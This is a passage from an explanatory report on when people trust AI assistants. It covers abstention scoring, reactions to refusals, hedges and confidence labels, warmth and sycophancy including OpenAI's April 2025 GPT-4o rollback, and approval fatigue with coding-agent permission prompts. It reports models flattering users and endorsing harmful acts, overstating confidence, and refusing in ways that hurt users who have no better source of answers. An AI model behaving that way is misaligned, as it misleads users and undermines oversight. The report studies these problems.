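The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model, despite making nearly three times as many errors. It would keep that lead only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 4% of the credit for a right one. The newer model also seems to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have got only about 12% right. Part of the difference may be due to the newer model's greater knowledge.

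But even the cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by answering nothing. Ravikumar cites an index with the same penalty on which only 3 of 36 models scored above zero.

OpenAI released the cautious model even though it was slightly less accurate, so benchmarks don't completely determine what developers build. Testers can also penalize wrong answers without telling the model, as *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does with products that look up documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or higher. This measures how the products behave for ordinary users, who don't attach scoring rules to their questions.

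Scoring abstention as zero assumes that the user can leave the question open. If she has to decide anyway, the right threshold depends on how well she would do alone, as in Bansal and colleagues' model. With a penalty of 9 for a mistake, the assistant should answer only above 90% confidence under the scoring rule. This is close to the 88% threshold worked out earlier for a user who is right 90% of the time. But a user who is right only half the time, and for whom deciding alone takes the same effort, should want every answer that is at least 48% likely to be right. Abstention therefore does the most harm to people who have no better source of answers.

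### How people react to refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the assistant refused to answer zero, two or four of them. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, either that the AI lacked relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the answers it did give were true and half were false.

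People rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. The average ratings, calculated from the published differences, were about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and 1.4 for refusals. People rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but their satisfaction fell about twice as much between a false answer and a refusal as between a true answer and a false one. A developer who trained an assistant purely on ratings like these would teach it never to refuse, because even an answer certain to be wrong would please people more than a refusal.

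When the assistant refused twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four times, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Over the whole session, two explained refusals lowered average satisfaction from 3.38 to 3.21. That is a small loss if mistakes have serious consequences, but participants had nothing to lose from a false answer, and they might have been more forgiving of refusals if they had.

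Refusing some questions didn't make the assistant's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that people did not read refusals as a sign of caution. Reading them that way would have been a mistake in this experiment, because half of the assistant's remaining answers were false however often it refused. An assistant that refused the questions it would have got wrong would be more accurate on the rest, but this study doesn't show whether people would notice. They may well need feedback to notice, since Jones and colleagues found that repeated conversations alone didn't systematically change how much people relied on an assistant.

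Nahar and colleagues also measured *need for cognitive closure*, or how strongly a person wants definite answers. People with a high need for closure gave worse overall ratings to assistants that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. An assistant that guesses instead of refusing may therefore most often mislead the users who most dislike refusals.

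### Hedges in the right and wrong places

An assistant can also answer and add a hedge, such as "I'm not sure this is right". Without one, people tend to trust the answer too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) defines the *calibration gap* as the difference between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. People thought the models were more accurate than they were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. The gap narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

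*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested what happens when hedges are well or badly placed. The study used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece, and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces and reports what it did. The person can't see the AI's board. In the experiment, 210 people took this person's place. They read each exchange up to one of the AI's messages, judged how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the choice.

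The AI, GPT-4.1, chose the right piece about 36% of the time. People who read its original messages estimated, on average, a 78% chance that its choice was right, and they accepted right and wrong choices equally often. The other groups saw the same choices with a different message or a view of the board. The last column below is estimated from the published averages.

| What people saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | Good decisions per 100 |
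|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 42 |
| Message and precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 56 |
| Description and perfectly placed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 67 |
| Description and the AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 54 |
| Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 68 |

To place the hedges perfectly, the researchers added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong choices and to none of the right ones. People accepted 59% of those hedged choices with the description alone and 34% with the hedge added. Acceptance of right choices fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. People who saw these hedges decided about as well as those who could see the board.

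No real assistant could place its hedges this way, because it would have to identify which of its choices were wrong, and then it could choose again. Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probabilities were widely spread. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong choices, but random hedges would have done almost as well, because about 64% of all the choices were wrong.

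These hedges put people off right choices more than wrong ones. Acceptance dropped from 87% to 49% for right choices with a hedge, and from 57% to 41% for wrong choices with one. Acceptance of wrong choices without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. Only 13 right choices had a hedge, and the researchers did not test the drop in their acceptance separately. The drop for hedged wrong choices could be due to chance. Overall, people decided about as well with these hedges as with the description alone.

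Badly placed hedges would do more harm with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong choices at the same rates as before, they would make about 59 good decisions in 100 with the AI's own hedges and 75 with the description alone. But a more accurate AI might hedge less often, which would reduce the harm.

The description cut acceptance of wrong choices by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, because people could compare it with what the person had asked for. It needed no estimate of uncertainty. When an assistant can't identify its doubtful answers, giving users something specific to check seems safer than hedging.

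### Confidence labels and sources

Some designs express doubt in a label beside the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* tested several of these on 5,151 US adults who use AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and some wrong answers were dangerous, such as one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Below the answer, people saw a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or nothing. Another version combined source icons with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt.

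On a five-point scale, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. In the same groups, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right, so a misleading expression of confidence could cancel out whatever people had noticed for themselves.

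Once the researchers told everyone whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust or to people's impression of the chatbot. Trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This isn't surprising, since people who know the answer no longer need an indicator. Outside an experiment, though, people often have only their first impression to act on.

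Trust also fell further overall after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones. The researchers suggest that chatbots should state their confidence conservatively, partly because a confident mistake reduces trust so much. Too much caution would put warnings on many right answers, which was the problem with the AI's own hedges in the puzzle. Each person rated a single answer and made no decision based on it, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use accurate labels over several weeks.

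### How good is the model's own estimate?

A label or hedge can be no better than the confidence estimate behind it, and that estimate depends on how developers obtain it. When GPT-4.1 chose a puzzle piece, it assigned an average probability of 97% to the text naming that piece, but it was right only 53% of the time across the full set of recordings. When Poelitz and colleagues asked it to state its probabilities instead, the average was 55%, very close to its actual accuracy. But the stated probabilities separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. On the harder recordings in the experiment with people, the AUC was 0.5.

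The model's stated uncertainty also failed to reflect one common kind of mistake. Adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, but the stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model often moved most of its probability to the wrong piece instead of dividing it between two similar ones, so hedging whenever the model is uncertain won't catch these errors.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer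 was right. The pattern was similar in four reasoning models.

Kumaran compared stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after correcting that probability for general overconfidence. The corrected probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence ratings in words. A user who reads "90% confident" may therefore learn mostly that the model would keep its answer. Many companies don't give outsiders access to the underlying probabilities, so outside developers can often use only stated confidence.

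Abstention can be equally misleading. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia questions, using Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.75. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 without it. Abstention depended much more on the wording of the prompt than on the penalty for a mistake.

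Some versions also declined questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which makes no sense if the model's confidence stays the same. One did this on up to 40% of the questions. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers, they barely responded to the threshold.

Larger models may do better, as the four in the *Nature* paper did, but the evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, answering improves a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 99%. The models still answered almost every question, even on very hard exams, and telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made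 almost no difference.

### Partial answers, percentages and thresholds

An assistant that doubts its full answer can still give a partial one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30" when asked for a date. The vaguer answer is more likely to be true and may be all the user needs. It is hard to grade with a score that has only three outcomes, and Ravikumar leaves the grading of partial answers as an open problem.

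Vague answers are also harder to check. In the puzzle recordings, the AI often repeated the person's ambiguous description, which did not show which piece it had picked. A good partial answer should therefore state precisely what the assistant has established and leave out the rest.

When a request is unclear, the assistant can ask a question. In replays of the puzzle, GPT-5 asked for clarification after 17% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6% and GPT-4.1 after 3.5%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece as on other turns (22% compared with 11%). Its questions were better targeted than GPT-4.1's hedges, but it still asked nothing on most turns where the original AI had chosen the wrong piece.

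Percentages seem more precise than words, and most of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* preferred them. But the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In the experiment, percentages produced slightly less initial trust than simple labels, but this doesn't show which is better, because neither was connected to whether the answer was right. Percentages also need to be informative, and those on the LSAT questions were not.

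If the confidence percentages are accurate, different users can set different thresholds. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. It is 96% confident on 50, 80% on 30 and 40% on 20, and it is right that often in each group.

| Answer only above | Right | Wrong | Left to the user | Points if a mistake costs 1 | Points if a mistake costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 0 | 60 | −100 |
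| 50% | 72 | 8 | 20 | 64 | 0 |
| 90% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 30 |

Someone writing a pub quiz might choose a threshold of 50%, and a pharmacist 90%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% avoids 6 wrong answers but withholds 24 right ones, leaving the user 30 more questions to work out alone. A company that sets one threshold for everybody will frustrate the quiz writer or endanger the pharmacist's patients.

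Models follow a stated threshold poorly, so it is better to have separate software compare the model's confidence with the user's setting and withhold answers that fall short. Wang and colleagues tried this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers. All ten models scored higher than when they chose whether to answer. On a scale where a wrong answer scores nearly −1 and an abstention scores 0, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, partly because of overconfidence, so users would have been better off with no answers at all on this exam. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91% and was typically off by 84 percentage points.

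Developers can correct for overconfidence by checking a model's confidence against questions with known answers, but the correction may not carry over to other questions. Moon corrected small models' confidence on one set of trivia questions, then used the corrected confidence to decide which questions to answer in another set. At a threshold of 0.75, this scored worse than just adding the line that made the models abstain 91% of the time. A company that lets users choose a threshold would therefore have to check the assistant's confidence on the kinds of questions its users ask, and check again whenever the model changes.

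## Does a warm and agreeable assistant win more trust than it deserves?

Users who can't tell how reliable an answer is may judge it by how the assistant talks to them. *Warmth* is a friendly, caring tone. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the facts support. "I can see why you were hurt, but you shouldn't have read her messages" is warm but not sycophantic. "Reading the messages was justified" has no particular warmth, but it may still be sycophantic.

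### How a friendly tone raises trust

A pleasant manner is a usability goal in its own right. OpenAI wrote of one ChatGPT update that tone and conversational flow shape whether the product "feels helpful or frustrating". In an earlier experiment with 24 search tasks, Bing's chatbot took people less effort than its ordinary search engine and satisfied them more on every task. They also felt more successful with the chatbot, although they did about equally well with both.

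Friendliness can raise trust because people read it as a sign of good intentions. In Lee and See's terms, it is evidence about purpose, and people infer from it that the advice is sound. This inference is often reasonable with a human adviser, since someone who cares about you has a reason to check the facts. A chatbot can use the same friendly tone for right and wrong answers, so people can learn little from its tone about whether an answer is correct.

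Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested the effect of tone by giving 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. Some participants got plain answers, while others got the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer.

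Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. Warmth raised the odds that people agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The odds rose almost as much when it was right, though that increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to agree in general, which would also help them accept correct answers. Warmth did not significantly change how often they consulted other sources.

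In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied conversational style with 477 people and an AI health assistant that gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments.

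They also tested three verification tools against having none: an icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button people had to click before continuing, and a button they could choose to click. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. That is far more than the 1% who click a source in Google's AI summaries, but these participants knew they were testing a new health assistant.

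People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the optional button may account for only part of the benefit. The experiment also can't show whether the tools improved judgment. The assistant gave only false information, so a tool that made people suspicious of everything would have looked just as good.

### Training models to be warmer

In those experiments, the researchers controlled what the chatbot told people, but training a model to be warmer can also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

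Before warmth training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on whether the questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories or medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version called the question an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

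The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, or about 60% of the original rate. For comparison, a model that goes from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 17 has a rise of 7 percentage points, or 70%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks. That range may describe particular models or kinds of message.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

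| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows come from different statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. But when users were sad, which is when they may most want a gentle reply, the gap was 60% wider than with the question alone.

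Several checks suggest that the training did not simply damage the models. Warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

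Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling the original models to be warm, without retraining them, also reduced accuracy in some cases, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b when the user stated a wrong belief. These prompts generally had a smaller and less consistent effect than training for warmth.

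A later paper, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), attributes much of the damage to training on this set of conversations, which differ from the models' earlier training data, rather than to the warm rewriting. This seems to conflict with the good results of the cold models, which were trained on the same conversations. One possible explanation is that a cold, direct style improves accuracy enough to hide the harm done by the data. Tone would then still explain the difference between warm and cold models, but only part of the difference between warm models and their originals.

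Neither result shows how much accuracy today's assistants lose by being friendly. Ibrahim and colleagues retrained finished models on a small set of examples, which is closer to what a small company might do to turn an existing model into a companion app. A large company can train for tone and accuracy together and fix errors as they appear. All five models are also older than today's assistants, and messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare.

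Training a model for empathy can make it less factual and honest, even with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that score well. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, models trained this way became more empathetic but scored lower on factual recall and honesty.

### Why people trust a flatterer

People often ask assistants about quarrels and personal decisions, where nobody can look up the right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They used three sets of messages:

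- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

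The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues don't say so. It matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because their human rate was zero by design.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in total then tested how this agreement affects users. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who got the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

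Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Some called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may be why users didn't notice it was missing.

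The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They also measured what people intended to do, and saying they want to return is weaker evidence than actually returning.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, giving both endorsements and criticisms in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a sycophantic assistant sound colder would probably not undo the harm.

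### What happens when a company trains on approval

A company can count ratings and return visits within days, but it rarely learns whether an assistant's advice ended a user's friendship. Training a model to win approval may reward the agreement that makes its advice worse. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to fix this, because sycophancy brings users back.

A small shift in training can change a model's behaviour. Suppose a user is wrong, and a company scores possible replies partly on correctness and partly on approval. An honest reply gets 1 for correctness and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0 for correctness and 0.8 for approval.

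| Weight on correctness | Weight on approval | Score of honest reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.600 | 0.640 |

Moving five points of weight to approval gives the flattering reply the highest score, even though users like it no more than before. Real training combines many more signals, but the example shows how a company could end up favoring flattery without intending to.

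Something similar may have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

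Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o reached all users on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

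This is the company's own early account, and it includes no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how much the ratings contributed. But it clearly shows a company taking user approval as evidence of quality when approval was no longer a reliable sign of it. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

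### When OpenAI took GPT-4o away

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. It had withdrawn the sycophantic update months earlier, but many people still loved the model. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one user wrote. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

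The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how most users felt. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) also found complaints in the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where 27% of posts around the time of the change expressed frustration with a model version, unhappiness about losing GPT-4o, or distress over missing conversations.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates could be about 100,000 people. A change that affects a tiny share of users can therefore upset many people, which gives a company another reason to keep a model agreeable.

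In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm to test whether newer models had become less caring. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). They conclude that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy.

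This doesn't follow, because Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to "be warm". They showed that GPT-5-mini could sound as empathetic as GPT-4o when told to, but users were complaining about how the new model behaved without that instruction. The researchers also scored the replies with their own AI-based system and tested only the smallest GPT-5 model.

### The case for warmth

Users may tell a warm assistant more about their problems, including a crisis it couldn't respond to if they never mentioned it. People are more likely to admit ignorance or distress when they don't expect judgment, as with the students who asked AI questions they were too embarrassed to ask a teaching assistant.

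*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* offers some indirect evidence. Among Reddit posts about regular use of ChatGPT, the share involving personal and emotional disclosure rose from 16% before GPT-4o's release to 28.8% afterwards. Among posts about ChatGPT's benefits, the share about mental health rose from 14% to 41%. GPT-4o's tone may have contributed to these increases, but so may wider publicity or a change in who was posting.

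Warmth might also make people more willing to accept correction. People do accept it from chatbots. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real and then discussed them with an AI. Their accuracy improved by 21% on average during these sessions. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the AI had fallen by 15.3%, so they may have learned to rely on the AI instead of learning to judge the news themselves. The experiment did not compare a warm AI with a cold one.

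The most useful evidence comes from the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues varied tone. With a neutral tone, sycophantic replies earned about 0.6 of a point more *moral trust*, or belief in the adviser's integrity, than non-sycophantic ones on a seven-point scale. With a warm tone, their estimates imply almost no difference. An honest adviser may therefore lose less trust by disagreeing kindly. However, the finding only just reached statistical significance, and a warm tone did not make people significantly more willing to apologise.

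### Keeping warmth without the flattery

Telling a model to put accuracy first can make it less sycophantic but also colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested this instruction on eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations. Without the instruction, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The instruction reduced sycophancy in every model, but seven of the eight then more often failed to give users validation they deserved, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test, two of four assistants still became colder when the instruction also explicitly permitted warmth.

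If a company measured only sycophancy, the accuracy instruction would look like a complete success, even though someone recently bereaved, or someone who is right about being mistreated at work, would get a worse reply. On factual questions, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model not to give in to users can also stop it from changing its answer when they present good evidence.

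A model could instead adapt its tone to the task, offering more comfort to someone in distress than to someone checking a dose. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, this approach was better for honesty and avoiding sycophancy, while training a model to be warm in every situation improved empathy more consistently. Neither approach was best on every task. Adapting tone is also harder when someone in distress asks about a dose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but have not tested this.

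OpenAI now also lets ChatGPT users choose a "Friendly" style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These options accommodate the different preferences that the GPT-4o protest revealed, and they would not reduce accuracy if they changed only the wording. But just prompting for warmth raised error rates in some of Ibrahim and colleagues' models, so a company needs to measure accuracy at each setting. The people who choose the warmest setting may be those who most often write when they are sad.

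Written guidelines address the conflict only in general terms. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the April 2025 update, but it had no launch test to enforce this rule. An earlier version of the Model Spec also set a default style that OpenAI described as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance around five values and relies more on the model's judgment where its instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The update also drops much of the detailed advice on style.

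These values can conflict when someone in distress is also mistaken, and a guideline is most useful if it shows what to do in that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases.

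A company could check whether a warm model is also sycophantic by writing test cases in pairs. Both users in a pair are equally upset about a quarrel, but the first was in the wrong and the second was in the right. A model passes if it comforts both users but agrees only with the second. It fails if it agrees with both, which is sycophantic, or lectures both, which is cold. User ratings alone would probably favour the model that agrees with both.

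## How closely will people supervise a system that acts for them?

An AI *agent* carries out tasks for the user instead of only answering questions. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands, and a driver assistance system steers and brakes a car. A user can check a chat assistant's answer before acting on it, but an agent may delete the wrong folder or hit a parked car before anyone reacts. Companies therefore ask users to supervise. Many coding agents request permission before they act, and driver assistance systems usually require the driver to watch the road the whole time.

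### Why people stop watching

Delegating a task saves effort only if the user can do something else in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

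People also come to think, from experience, that watching is unnecessary. Suppose a car needs its driver's help once every 10 hours, on average, at unpredictable moments. A driver who looks away a tenth of the time will drive for an average of 100 hours before the car needs her while she isn't watching. Until then, looking away seems harmless. If the manufacturer improves the car so that it needs help only once every 100 hours, and she responds by not watching at all, she will still miss one such moment every 100 hours. The tenfold improvement in reliability will have made driving more convenient for her but no safer.

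Permission requests have the same problem. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a developer who reads them all spends 83 minutes, nearly all of it on safe requests, for every dangerous one she stops.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It described *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. By August, users approved 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude Code sets out what it intends to do.

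These rates don't measure how carefully people checked. Most requests are probably harmless, so someone who read every one might also approve 97%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface were irreversible, although those agents did many kinds of work besides coding. Users may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which is easy to request before the work starts.

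Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to see whether people notice a dangerous request, and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

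Fatigue may explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't easily explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Some may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" in their own work, and others may not have understood the commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in real products show a single line of raw code, while plans and side-by-side views of file changes give the user far more information.

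*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. The reports show that even a careful reader could approve something harmful, though they can't show how often prompts fail.

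Anthropic's experiment is also limited evidence about ordinary work. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify changing it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful, but the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who had passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half.

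### Evidence from other researchers

Reviewers of AI-written code also seem to become less demanding with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

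Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than a justified rise in trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation because they didn't measure code quality directly.

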